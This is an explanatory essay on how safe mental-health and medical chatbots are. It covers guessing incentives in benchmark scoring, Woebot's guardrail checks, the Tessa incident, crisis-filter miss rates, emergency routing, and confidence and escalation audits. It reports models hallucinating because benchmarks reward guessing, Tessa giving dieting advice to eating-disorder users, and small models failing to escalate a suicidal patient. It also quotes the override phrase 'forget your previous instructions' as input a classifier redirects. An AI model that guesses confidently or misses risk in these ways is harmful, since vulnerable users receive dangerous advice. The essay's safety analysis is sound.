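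Two small experiments show how unpredictable the influence of instructions can be. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the paper, published in *Nature* in 2026, reports the second experiment. With no special instruction, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63.2 percent of a set of obscure factual questions. When the prompt told it always to make its best guess, it declined 1.5 percent, and its wrong answers rose from 20.8 to 76.7 percent.

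The first instruction had no visible effect, while the second almost eliminated the model's caution. Developers train models to give system prompts priority over what users type, but the model computes its reply from both, so a persistent user can sometimes shift the replies too.

### Facts that arrive late

An LLM can use far more context than a script can. Its reply can depend on everything in the conversation, up to a length limit, and nobody has to write thousands of conversation paths in advance. But the most important facts may come late, after the conversation has settled into a pattern.

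Suppose a user asks for a meal plan, and the chatbot spends twenty messages helping her adjust it. She then mentions that her periods stopped in March. A doctor would suspect that she was eating too little and would reconsider all the earlier advice. The model produces a likely continuation of the conversation, which is mostly friendly discussion of meals, half of it written by the model itself. It may well keep discussing meals in the same way, possibly adding a line about seeing a doctor. Training on human ratings may do little to correct this if people rate single replies, since each piece of advice looked fine when the chatbot gave it.

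Newer models are better at combining facts. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which GPT-4 recognised how a history of depression and access to weapons interact, while the older GPT-3.5 did not. Connecting two facts in a case description is probably easier than doing so across a long conversation.

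### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues offer a more general explanation of why models answer when they shouldn't. Their argument about hallucinations, meaning plausible but false statements, has one part about prediction and another about tests.

The first part of "Why Language Models Hallucinate" starts from the observation that producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. It proves that, after the prediction stage of training, a model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice the rate at which the same model, used as a classifier, would misjudge whether a statement is valid. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so no model can work them out from other facts. For these, the expected error rate is at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear once, the model should get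 at least about 20 percent of them wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of things that appear once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen.

This minimum applies only to some clinical questions. The side effects of Nora's new tablet are partly like birthdays, because a model can't reliably infer them from other drugs. But the signs of mania form a pattern, so a model could learn to recognise them in a case unlike any in its training text.

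The second part of the argument is that later tuning doesn't get rid of the false answers because of how LLMs are tested. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's chance of being right is p, it scores p points on average by answering and zero by declining, so answering gives a higher average score whenever p is above zero. Developers choose between models, and between ways of training them, partly by these scores, so they end up favouring models that guess.

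Kalai and colleagues propose deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the question. The average score for answering is then:

p − (1−p) × t/(1−t)

Multiplying by (1−t), which is positive, leaves p − t. So answering beats declining exactly when p is greater than t.

Suppose a model has a 60 percent chance of being right about whether Nora's tablet is waking her at four in the morning. The best choice depends on the penalty:

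| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 | "I don't know" |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.6 − 3.6 = −3.0 | "I don't know" |

Most tests work as shown in the first row. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth, WildBench, "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer containing made-up facts.

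The *Nature* version of the paper shows how scoring models on accuracy alone can favor the worse one. On the same obscure questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6 percent right and GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent, but o4-mini got 76.8 percent wrong, nearly four times as many as GPT-5-mini. The paper also tests a simple remedy on four larger models, in which the model generates two answers and declines to respond if they disagree. This reduced errors in all four but also reduced accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would have a reason to leave it out.

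None of this makes false answers inevitable. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, points out that models can abstain when uncertain. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that would never hallucinate because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. This is more or less a rule-based chatbot with a fallback, and it would be just as limited.

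Developers can also train a model not to guess. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the training included the threshold for answering, and false answers to hard mathematics problems fell quickly as the threshold rose. They reached zero at a threshold of 1, but a system can achieve that by declining every question.

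The argument fits clinical conversations only in part. It assumes that a question has a right answer, but there is no single right reply to "my father died on Sunday". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that it also treats all errors as equally bad, yet misjudging an overdose does far more harm than getting a birthday wrong. They considered it impractical to match the penalty to real harms across every use of a general model. A company with a narrow product, such as a chatbot for sleep advice, might be able to do so.

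The scoring scheme gives "I don't know" zero points, but in a clinic it could be the worst reply to someone in crisis. An unsure clinician can ask another question or call a colleague, but the basic scheme includes neither option.

Confidence is also the wrong test when a question is outside a chatbot's intended scope, because the chatbot should abstain even if it knows the answer. The guessing argument deals only with knowledge. By Jacobson's account, Therabot's advice about sexually transmitted disease was mostly sound, and a perfectly calibrated model that was likely to be right would have scored well by giving it.

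### What training does achieve

LLMs handle unfamiliar wording, such as Nora's line about drawers, far better than rules do. Golden and Aboujaoude also conclude that LLMs handle emotional messages and long exchanges better than rule-based chatbots, which often failed at both.

*The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now* describes an informal test from June 2025 in which Hepburn sent several chatbots a message about feeling overwhelmed and having "thoughts of not wanting to be here". The message didn't contain the word "suicide". ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot all offered crisis resources. Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters, had a safety feature that seemed to depend on particular words, and the message did not trigger it. One message per chatbot is very little evidence, but a word list would be expected to miss a message like this.

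Training can also carry over to combinations of problems that don't appear in the training dialogues. Jacobson gives the example of a person who drinks at parties to dull their social anxiety. A conventional app treats anxiety and alcohol in separate modules. A generative chatbot can discuss them as one problem, even if no training dialogue paired them in that way. This is a large practical benefit because most therapy patients have overlapping problems.

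The *Nature* version of the paper reports that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early LLMs. It also reports February 2026 tests of four leading models on 4,326 obscure factual questions. With no instructions about scoring, Gemini 3 Pro answered 71 percent correctly and about 28 percent wrongly. GPT-5 got 49 percent right and about 44 percent wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 got only 37 percent right but declined about a third of the questions, which kept its errors to about 30 percent.

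All four models declined to answer more often when the prompt announced a larger penalty for mistakes, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, and answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have scored higher. The questions were obscure, so these error rates don't apply to ordinary health questions, and developers have since released stronger models.

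The clinical evidence on progress is older and less encouraging. Golden and Aboujaoude cite a study by Moore and colleagues in which newer, larger models were not consistently better at responding to sensitive mental health prompts. In the studies that Elbarbary and colleagues reviewed, chatbots mostly agreed with experts about very low and very high suicide risk but failed to distinguish the levels in between. Those studies date from 2021 to 2025, and their newest models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) are all older than the four in the February tests.

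## Do guardrails around a language model close the gap?

Developers of hybrid chatbots accept that the LLM will sometimes reply badly and rely on guardrails to catch those replies. But they write each guardrail with particular dangers in mind, so a message or reply that nobody anticipated may pass them all.

### One message through Woebot's guardrails

Woebot Health tested such a design in October 2023. *Safety and User Experience* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental version of Woebot that used an LLM for a few narrow tasks. It reflected users' moods and problems back to them, and helped them challenge negative thoughts and keep a gratitude journal.

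Take the invented user who sleeps three hours a night and has never felt better. Woebot asks how he is, and he types, "Amazing, I only need three hours' sleep now." The software then applies five checks:

1. A classifier screens the message for concerning language. Woebot Health trained it to flag clear intent to harm oneself or others, or such action in the recent past. A flagged message never reaches the LLM, and the user gets the option of viewing helplines. This man has expressed no such intent, so his message continues.
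2. A second classifier decides whether the message is on topic. It redirects gibberish, unrelated questions and commands such as "forget your previous instructions". The man has answered the question, so he passes again.
3. The software puts his message into a prompt with a short set of rules. The model must not diagnose, give medical advice, use offensive language or answer off-topic questions. If it can't answer, it should apologise and repeat its request.
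4. Microsoft's content filter, which came with the company's access to the model, screens both the prompt and the reply for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm.
5. Woebot's own software checks that the reply has the right format and contains no word from a banned list.

A cheerful reply would pass all five checks, and each check would have worked as its developers intended. Woebot asked users in a good mood to write about things they were grateful for, so the man would probably list three. The rule against diagnosing is sensible in a self-help product, but here it might even make the model less likely to suggest that he see a doctor about possible mania.

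### The trial

Before the trial, testers played 42 made-up people with different histories and negative thoughts, and saw no violations. The company then randomly assigned 160 US adults to use either the generative version (81 people) or a rule-based version of the same product (79 people) for two weeks. The comparison is useful because the two versions had the same features and differed mainly in whether an LLM helped produce the replies.

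The two versions differed most in how well they understood users. Woebot would summarise a user's problem and ask whether the summary was right. Users confirmed it in 286 of 292 cases (98 percent) with the generative version and 178 of 258 (69 percent) with the rule-based version, which is a strong argument for using an LLM.

Still, the measure is undemanding. In the paper's example, a user types that today was stressful and they are depressed. Woebot says it sounds as though the stress has left them feeling down, and the user replies, "pretty much". People can confirm a summary like that even if it leaves out something a clinician would worry about. Users' satisfaction and sense of a bond with Woebot were about the same in both groups.

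After the trial, two members of the study team read each of the 2,207 generated replies and found no guardrail violations. No serious adverse events occurred, and the team attributed no adverse events to the app.

The trial excluded anyone who had attempted suicide in the past year or had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent, so the first check probably wasn't tested hard. It still flagged at least one message from each of 17 people in the generative group, but Campellone and colleagues don't report how many flags were correct or how many messages it should have flagged but didn't. Woebot Health funded the study and employed all its authors, so the company's own staff judged whether its guardrails had worked. OpenAI has since retired the main model, text-davinci-003, and a newer model might respond differently to the same instructions. A two-week trial with 81 people is also too short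 and small to rule out rare harms.

### Four replies that passed every check

The reviewers noted four replies that they considered undesirable even though none broke a rule. Three were replies in Spanish, in a single session, to a user who had typed in Spanish. The fourth went to someone who had said only that they were feeling "hungover". Woebot replied that heavy drinking is a common cause and "can mean having a good time and creating memories".

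The user had said nothing about a good time. The model had to produce an empathetic reply to a single word, so it made a pleasant guess. For someone who drinks alone every night, the guess would be badly wrong. But the reply met the only criteria for a pass, because it gives no advice, makes no diagnosis, offends nobody and stays on topic. It resembles Tessa's praise for a user who hated herself, except that nobody wrote this reply in advance. The next hungover user might get a different one, so an engineer can't fix the problem by editing one line.

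The Spanish replies were harmless in themselves. The results count them as passes because no rule on the list mentioned language, although the paper's limitations section calls them "a guardrail break". But the first check might have missed a suicidal message in Spanish if Woebot Health trained its classifiers only on English, which would have been reasonable for a trial restricted to people who could read and write it.

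The 100 percent pass rate means the model did none of the things the company had listed. The four odd replies were found only because the reviewers also noted other behaviour that bothered them. A reply that overlooked a veiled mention of suicide would have passed too, since the criteria didn't include recognising risk. Woebot Health could add a rule against speaking well of heavy drinking, but that would address only this case.

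### Filters for listed dangers

A filter can miss even a danger on its list. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025), Nelson, Wong and colleagues tested three filters on 1,800 simulated messages, half of which described crises such as abuse, psychosis, eating-disorder behaviour and suicidal thoughts. A general-purpose filter from OpenAI caught 42 percent of the crisis messages and one from NVIDIA caught 76 percent. A filter from Verily, the health technology company that employed most of the researchers, caught 99 percent.

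The general-purpose filters did badly partly because their categories didn't include all of these crises. On a second set of 794 messages focused on suicide and self-harm, OpenAI's filter caught 88 percent of true cases and NVIDIA's caught 91 percent, although NVIDIA had used some of those messages in training. Woebot's fourth check was a different general-purpose filter.

Verily's filter still caught 98 percent of true cases in the second set, but its specificity fell from 99 to 86 percent. The harmless messages in the first set were about things like appointments, insurance and lab results, which are easy to tell apart from a crisis. Many harmless messages to a mental health chatbot are sad or angry, so its operators would probably see a specificity closer to 86 percent.

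In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, where most of the team worked. Ash combines an LLM built for these conversations with a separate classifier for suicide and self-harm. The team used another LLM to search 20,000 sessions for signs of suicide or self-harm risk. Clinicians read the sessions that only this search had flagged and confirmed 80 cases that the classifier had missed. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and for how close they were to it, and the classifier did not flag the user's later messages written only in that code.

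In 77 of the 80 sessions, Ash's conversational model gave crisis resources without prompting from the classifier. This reverses the usual picture, in which guardrails catch the model's mistakes, and suggests that a company shouldn't rely on a filter to make up for a poor model. However, the audit searched only for suicide and self-harm, so it doesn't show how Ash handles mania or a question about tablets.

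### Tessa's update

Results from testing a hybrid chatbot apply to the version tested. The version of Tessa that researchers studied and patched, described in the 2022 paper, gave prewritten replies. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US non-profit, put Tessa on its website in February 2022, and the company Cass, formerly X2AI, ran it for free. Later that year, Cass added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI to compose new replies.

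In late May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Tessa started with tips on healthy eating and soon told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week, should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and should aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Maxwell sent screenshots to NEDA, which took Tessa offline less than 24 hours later.

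NEDA first told Cheddar News that the chatbot "was hacked". In an email to VentureBeat, NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, described a 600 percent surge in traffic and "bad actors trying to trick Tessa". She said that off-message replies made up 0.1 percent of more than 25,000 messages, or roughly 25. Maxwell's opening question was one that any visitor to an eating-disorder website might ask, though some visitors may well have been trying to trick the chatbot.

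Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, later said that the generative feature was part of a 2022 "systems upgrade" and that NEDA's contract covered it. Thompson said that Cass had never told NEDA about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it. The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023) reports the same disagreement. Neither report quotes the contract, so readers can't tell who was right. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the team that built Tessa, didn't know the cause but told KATC that it was probably a bug or "a feature turned on" that allowed ChatGPT-like replies.

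In October 2022, NEDA had already passed on a complaint that Tessa was urging a user to replace "unhealthy" snacks such as chips with "healthy" ones. Rauws attributed that advice to the prewritten script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. Rauws said that NEDA also reported a bad answer from the generative feature early in 2023, and that Cass dealt with it right away. Thompson said she didn't know which incident he meant. If Rauws is right, someone at NEDA had already seen output from a feature that its chief executive didn't know existed.

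Cass had guardrails. Rauws told The Wall Street Journal that the feature drew only on authoritative sources and attached disclaimers to its answers, and that the weight-loss advice included a recommendation to consult a healthcare provider. These precautions may reduce factual errors, but the main problem was who received the advice. Maxwell herself said it might sound harmless to most people. Authoritative material on weight loss is mostly for people who can safely lose weight, but Tessa's users were on an eating-disorder charity's website.

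The favourable research on Tessa, including a trial that followed users for six months, was done on a version without the new feature. Tessa's name, website and stated purpose did not change with the update, so NEDA could easily keep relying on that research. Operators can guard against this by telling partners about every change and repeating the same tests after each one.

Small changes to a guardrail can affect how many replies it blocks. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that applies fixed rules to a chatbot's replies. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology decided what the rules should require. An LLM answers factual questions about each exchange, and software uses the answers to apply the rules. The team revised the guardrail and reran it on 500 replies to borderline prompts that other safety filters had mostly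 judged harmless. The revised version blocked 16 percent of the replies, up from 6 percent. The trainees' rule changes accounted for a net 6 of the 50 extra blocks, and new wording in the questions to the LLM accounted for the rest. The team could trace this because it had scored the same 500 exchanges before and after the revision.

### Sending emergencies to a human first

Some newer designs keep the LLM away from emergencies altogether. *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (Guan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes Healink, which answers patients' questions after they have seen a doctor. A router first sorts incoming messages. If a patient reports chest pain, severe bleeding, anaphylaxis (a life-threatening allergic reaction) or suicidal thoughts, the router sends the message to a clinician and the LLM never replies. Developers hard-coded these triggers, so the LLM can't override them. This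 is an advantage over an instruction in a prompt, which only makes a bad reply less likely.

The software still has to recognise that "an elephant is sitting on my chest" means chest pain, so Guan and colleagues go too far when they argue that the router protects the most vulnerable patients however they phrase their messages. They report no miss rate for the router. In a blinded comparison, physicians rated Healink's answers above those of practising doctors, but the questions came from patients with an established diagnosis and a current prescription, so the result has little bearing on emergencies.

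If an emergency isn't on the list, the message goes on to the rest of the system. Suppose a mother writes, three days after a visit about her son's earache, that he has a stiff neck and can't bear the light. A doctor would worry about meningitis. If no trigger covers these symptoms, Healink goes on to compare the message with the boy's record. According to the paper, it ends the session with an explanatory message if the symptoms are inconsistent with the patient's known diagnosis. Guan and colleagues intended this check to prevent made-up answers and mix-ups between patients, but the symptoms of a new emergency often don't fit the old diagnosis. If the check lets the message through, the LLM writes a reply that may or may not tell her to go to hospital.

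A test of MATRI, a maternal health chatbot for India, indicates how much a first-stage router can miss (Jha, Jain and colleagues, *MATRI*, 2026). The router checks each message for fixed patterns covering six kinds of emergency, including heavy bleeding, seizures and domestic violence, and compares the message's meaning with 22 descriptions of dangerous symptoms. If either method finds a match, MATRI sends advice that experts wrote in advance. Otherwise the LLM drafts a reply, and a second check can replace the draft with the experts' advice if it suggests a serious risk.

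The team tested MATRI on 450 queries in three languages, 270 of which described someone who needed care the same day or immediately. MATRI escalated 239 of the 270 and missed 31. It also escalated 24 queries that didn't need it. Of these 263 escalations, only 103 came from the first stage. Even if all 103 were correct, the first stage alone would have missed 167 of the 270 cases, or 62 percent. The check on the LLM's draft caught most of the cases the first stage missed. Of the 31 cases that both stages missed, 27 needed care the same day and 4 needed it immediately.

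The fixed patterns can also miss real symptoms. To avoid false alarms from phrases like "no chest pain", a pattern doesn't fire if a word such as "no" or "not" appears in the 50 characters before the match. If the rule works as described, "I could not sleep because of chest pain" wouldn't trigger the pattern either, although the comparison of meanings might still catch the message.

Noora Health, a non-profit whose nurses answer more than 50,000 medical queries a month from families in India, uses the two components in the opposite order. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an LLM first translates each message into symptoms from a fixed vocabulary of 184. A set of 231 rules then determines whether those symptoms amount to an emergency. The system caught 81 percent of 147 test emergencies, compared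 with 57 percent for an earlier version in which the LLM made that decision using a list of danger signs.

Jagga and colleagues acknowledge that the system will miss an emergency if the symptoms are not in its vocabulary or no rule covers the circumstances. During development, it missed a woman who wrote that nine months were complete and her operation date had passed, because the vocabulary had no entry for an overdue pregnancy. It missed another woman with a blood pressure of 167 because the relevant rule applied only to women enrolled as high-risk. Clinicians can fix such gaps without changing the LLM's instructions, and they have added 48 rules since the system went live in June 2026.

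When Noora's software misses an emergency, the message still goes to a nurse, though perhaps later than it should, whereas Healink's LLM may answer an emergency that its router misses. No list of rules will ever be complete, so what happens to the messages they miss probably matters more than the number of rules. But having a nurse answer every message is expensive, and most chatbots exist to avoid that cost.

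A simpler default is to assume the worst whenever the software is unsure. If Lyu and colleagues' guardrail can't determine whether a conversation involves self-harm, it assumes that it does and requires the reply to include a crisis resource. Its false-alarm rate for crises was 48 percent, compared with 28 percent when the same LLM judged conversations directly. The team had no evidence that the cautious default caught any crisis that a less cautious one would miss, but the two clinicians chose to keep it after seeing its drawbacks.

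The team also used a program to check all 393,216 valid combinations of facts and proved that the rules were consistent with one another, but this doesn't prove that the rules cover everything that matters. The cautious default applies only when the software detects uncertainty. The man who feels wonderful on three hours' sleep reports no distress, no trouble coping and no thought of harm, so the LLM could answer every question about him with confidence and the guardrail would allow a cheerful reply.

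## Can a chatbot recognise that it is out of its depth?

The cautious default in Lyu and colleagues' guardrail applied only when the software detected uncertainty. A more general safeguard would be a chatbot that could detect unfamiliar messages on any topic and then abstain or escalate. Engineers have four main ways of attempting this, each of which depends on an assumption that can fail. They can train a classifier on examples of out-of-scope messages, set a threshold on a model's confidence, compare several answers to the same question, or ask the model how sure it is.

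### Training on out-of-scope examples

The most direct method is to collect messages that the chatbot should not handle and train its intent classifier to treat them as one more category. This assumes that future out-of-scope messages will resemble the collected ones, but the messages in this category have nothing in common except that they don't belong in any of the others.

*When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) reports a test of the method on a public collection of requests covering 150 purposes, plus 1,000 test messages that fit none of them. A classifier trained on examples of both recognised 58 percent of the out-of-scope messages. Claude Haiku 4.5, an LLM given only the list of purposes and the option of answering "out of scope", recognised 86 percent. But the LLM sorted only 89 percent of the ordinary requests correctly, against 96 percent for the classifier.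 The paper's figures also imply that about 84 percent of the LLM's out-of-scope flags were right, against 98 percent of the classifier's.

In another experiment, Rodrigues and Vas trained a classifier on half of the purposes, with no out-of-scope category, and then gave it requests from the other half. It got none right, because it could only assign labels it already had. Matching requests to the wrong label also caused the problems with Tessa and Woebot. The LLM got about 94 percent right on either half when given the list of purposes for that half.

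These were short requests to general-purpose assistants, and people in distress are rarely so clear. Still, the result suggests that an LLM can often detect whether a message falls within a product's written scope. It is harder to detect whether the system has the knowledge to reply well.

### Setting a threshold on confidence

A confidence threshold requires no out-of-scope examples. A classifier gives each category a probability, and the software treats a message as doubtful if the highest probability is below a set level. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) describes this as a common baseline. The method relies on unfamiliar messages producing low probabilities.

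Chatbots often don't recognise when they are out of their depth. Suppose the classifier in Nora's sleep chatbot has three categories: trouble falling asleep, waking in the night and waking too early. The man who feels wonderful on three hours' sleep writes in. His message resembles the third category far more than the other two, so the classifier might give that category a probability of 0.95. This probability is relative to the other two categories, so it can be high even when none of the three fits.

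Shaheen and Mendelson looked inside the LLM instead. Their software records which internal features are active as the model processes in-scope messages, and flags a message if its sequence of features is unusual. They tested it on two kinds of unfamiliar text: "far" examples, which came from a different source and were about different things, and "near" examples, which had the same style and differed only in meaning. The near examples were substantially harder to detect. On the same collection of 150 purposes, the method did much worse with the smaller of the two models they used.

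A request for a pasta recipe is far from a sleep chatbot's scope, but the three-hour sleeper's message is near it. Many dangerous messages are probably like his, because people tend to bring a sleep chatbot problems that look like sleep problems.

### Sending only the doubtful messages to an LLM

Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, combined a threshold with a second check. Their company, Telepathy Labs, runs a dialogue system that handles tens of thousands of interactions a day, so they wanted to avoid using an LLM for every message. Their system works in three steps:

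1. A small, fast classifier picks the most likely category.
2. A separate program tries to reconstruct its numerical representation of the message from patterns in the training messages. The worse the reconstruction, the higher the uncertainty score.
3. If the score is below the threshold, the classifier's choice stands. Otherwise an LLM receives descriptions of the classifier's top three categories and either picks one or declares the message out of scope.

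The team trained the LLM by showing it ordinary messages alongside three wrong categories and teaching it to reject all three. They used no real out-of-scope messages.

The system was tested on three public sets of messages from live chatbots, two for online shops and one for a gaming company. It recognised between 74 and 84 percent of out-of-scope messages when the threshold was low enough to send many messages to the LLM. Its average F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed and mistaken labels, was 0.76, slightly above the 0.75 of the best earlier method. Sending every message to the LLM did no better. The system did worse on the company's own data, 6,492 real messages. Even when the LLM checked every message, it recognised only 70 percent of the out-of-scope ones, and about half of its out-of-scope flags were wrong.

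The weak point is the second step. Between 2 and 30 percent of out-of-scope messages in the public data sets, depending on the set and the threshold, produced too little uncertainty to reach the LLM. The classifier had no out-of-scope category, so it assigned each of these messages an ordinary one.

### Comparing several answers

Engineers can also generate several answers to one question and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Kalai and colleagues' two-answer remedy worked this way. This assumes that a model's answers will differ each time if it lacks the relevant information.

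*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides some clinical evidence, using models from three companies instead of running one model several times. The models answered 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient had suffered kidney injury after a scan. Each could answer yes, no, not enough data, or medically ambiguous. All three agreed on 556 questions, two agreed on 183, and none agreed on 11. Clinicians who reviewed a sample reached the same answer as the models in all 46 unanimous cases, but agreed with the majority in only 18 of 24 split ones. Pairs of clinicians also disagreed more often on the split cases, so disagreement between models does seem to indicate that a case is hard.

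The perfect score for unanimous cases probably overstates how well the models did, because the clinicians worked from the models' reports and did not search the records themselves. If all three models missed something, the clinicians might have missed it too.

Checking whether AI systems agree also doesn't protect against a mistake they share. Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 systems, and one of the records described a patient with cirrhosis and fluid in the abdomen. It contained no test of the fluid, so nobody could confirm or exclude an infection there, and the correct answer was that data were lacking. Thirteen systems gave a definite answer anyway, with reported confidence between 78 and 100 percent. Twelve of them gave the same answer, so software that looked for disagreement would have found very little.

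### Asking the model how sure it is

The easiest method is to ask the model for a confidence score with each answer. This assumes that the score helps predict whether the answer is right, which researchers check in two ways.

One is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, and calculate:

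ECE = sum over the bins of (share of all answers in the bin) × |average confidence − share correct|

A perfect score is 0. According to *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), researchers generally consider a system well calibrated if it scores below 0.05.

The other is ranking, which is measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if a model's three right answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and its two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.5, the right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

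A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Imagine two chatbots that give the same ten answers about medicines, nine right and one wrong:

| | Confidence in the nine right answers | Confidence in the wrong answer | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Chatbot B | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 1 |

Chatbot A gives every answer a confidence score of 0.9 and is right nine times out of ten, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to pick out which answer to check. Chatbot B is badly calibrated but much more useful, because only its wrong answer scores below 0.6, and a threshold set there would send just that answer to a pharmacist. For deciding when to escalate, ranking answers by how likely they are to be right matters more than calibration, although someone still has to find the right threshold.

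A model's confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well and still be high for most of its errors. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol in September 2026 on 1,373 medical examination questions, asking for a probability for every option. The model's confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.80, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.146. But 93 percent of its answers had a confidence of 0.9 or more, including 180 of its 237 errors. If a clinic had sent every answer below 0.9 to a doctor, the doctor would have received 93 questions and caught only the other 57 errors. Even if the clinic had accepted only about the most confident half of the answers, about 6 percent of those would have been wrong.

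People may be better than chatbots at recognising when they are out of their depth. On *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a human tester was better calibrated than any of the models, whose expected calibration error (lower is better) ranged from 0.067 for GPT-5 to 0.344 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

### An audit of escalation

Exam questions don't show whether a model will hand over a case when it should. In October 2026, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, tested this directly. They wrote 40 scenarios, ten for each of four kinds of work: updating a patient's notes, looking up evidence, replying to patients' messages and routing calls to a nurse line. Each scenario came in two wordings and five versions, which made 400 synthetic episodes. In the clean version the information was complete and consistent. The other four each changed one thing:

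- Missing: a fact that the decision depends on is absent.
- Outdated: an old summary repeats a fact that newer information has replaced.
- Conflicting: two sources contradict each other, or the patient plays down worrying findings.
- Late: a warning sign arrives only after the request.

The model had to choose one of four actions (answer, ask for clarification, abstain or escalate) and give its confidence and a short reason. The right action could change between versions. For a routine request to refill a thyroid medicine, the model was supposed to answer the clean version, ask for clarification if the dose was missing, and escalate if the patient then reported signs of too much thyroid hormone.

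Zheng and colleagues ran five open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models had between 1.7 and 9.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. Each model went through the episodes once with neutral instructions and once with instructions to look for missing, outdated and conflicting information and for late warning signs, and to treat a missed escalation as worse than a needless one. The researchers set aside 80 episodes for tuning and took their results from the other 320, 100 of which required escalation.

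| Model | Accuracy on clean cases, uncertainty prompt | Escalations missed, neutral prompt | Escalations missed, uncertainty prompt | AUROC of stated confidence, uncertainty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.91 | 98% | 97% | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.70 | 90% | 90% | 0.70 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.53 | 36% | 48% | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.91 | 54% | 46% | 0.77 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.97 | 48% | 32% | 0.67 |

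All three Qwen models did well on the clean cases, but the smallest missed nearly every escalation, and even the best, which scored 0.97 on clean cases, missed about a third. A developer who tested only clean cases would not have seen these failures. Outdated summaries had little effect on the three models, but on the conflicting versions accuracy fell to 0 and 0.12 for the two smaller models and was 0.78 for the largest.

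The models often identified the danger and then chose too mild an action. In the thyroid scenario, Gemma named the symptoms of excess hormone in its stated reason but only asked for clarification. Llama asked for clarification in 70 percent of the episodes that required escalation. The uncertainty prompt made Gemma worse, apparently because the checklist steered it towards asking instead of escalating. In the most alarming failure, a patient disclosed active suicidal thoughts after a visit, and the smallest model still drafted a note recording improvement, with a confidence of 0.90.

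The models' stated confidence was little help in spotting errors. It averaged between 0.83 and 0.95 and barely differed between right and wrong decisions. Expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, ranged from 0.10 to 0.54. The best-calibrated model, Qwen3.5-9B, was among the worse models at ranking its failures. When Zheng and colleagues tuned a policy that escalated on low confidence alone, the best setting they found left every model's decisions unchanged.

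### The risk score

They then added a simple layer of rules on top of the models. Three detectors searched the text for fixed phrases. C is 1 if the text contains signs of a conflict, M is 1 if it contains signs of missing information, and H is 1 if it mentions a high-risk symptom. Otherwise each is 0. The layer combines them with the model's confidence into a risk score:

R = w_u × (1 − confidence) + w_c × C + w_m × M + w_h × H

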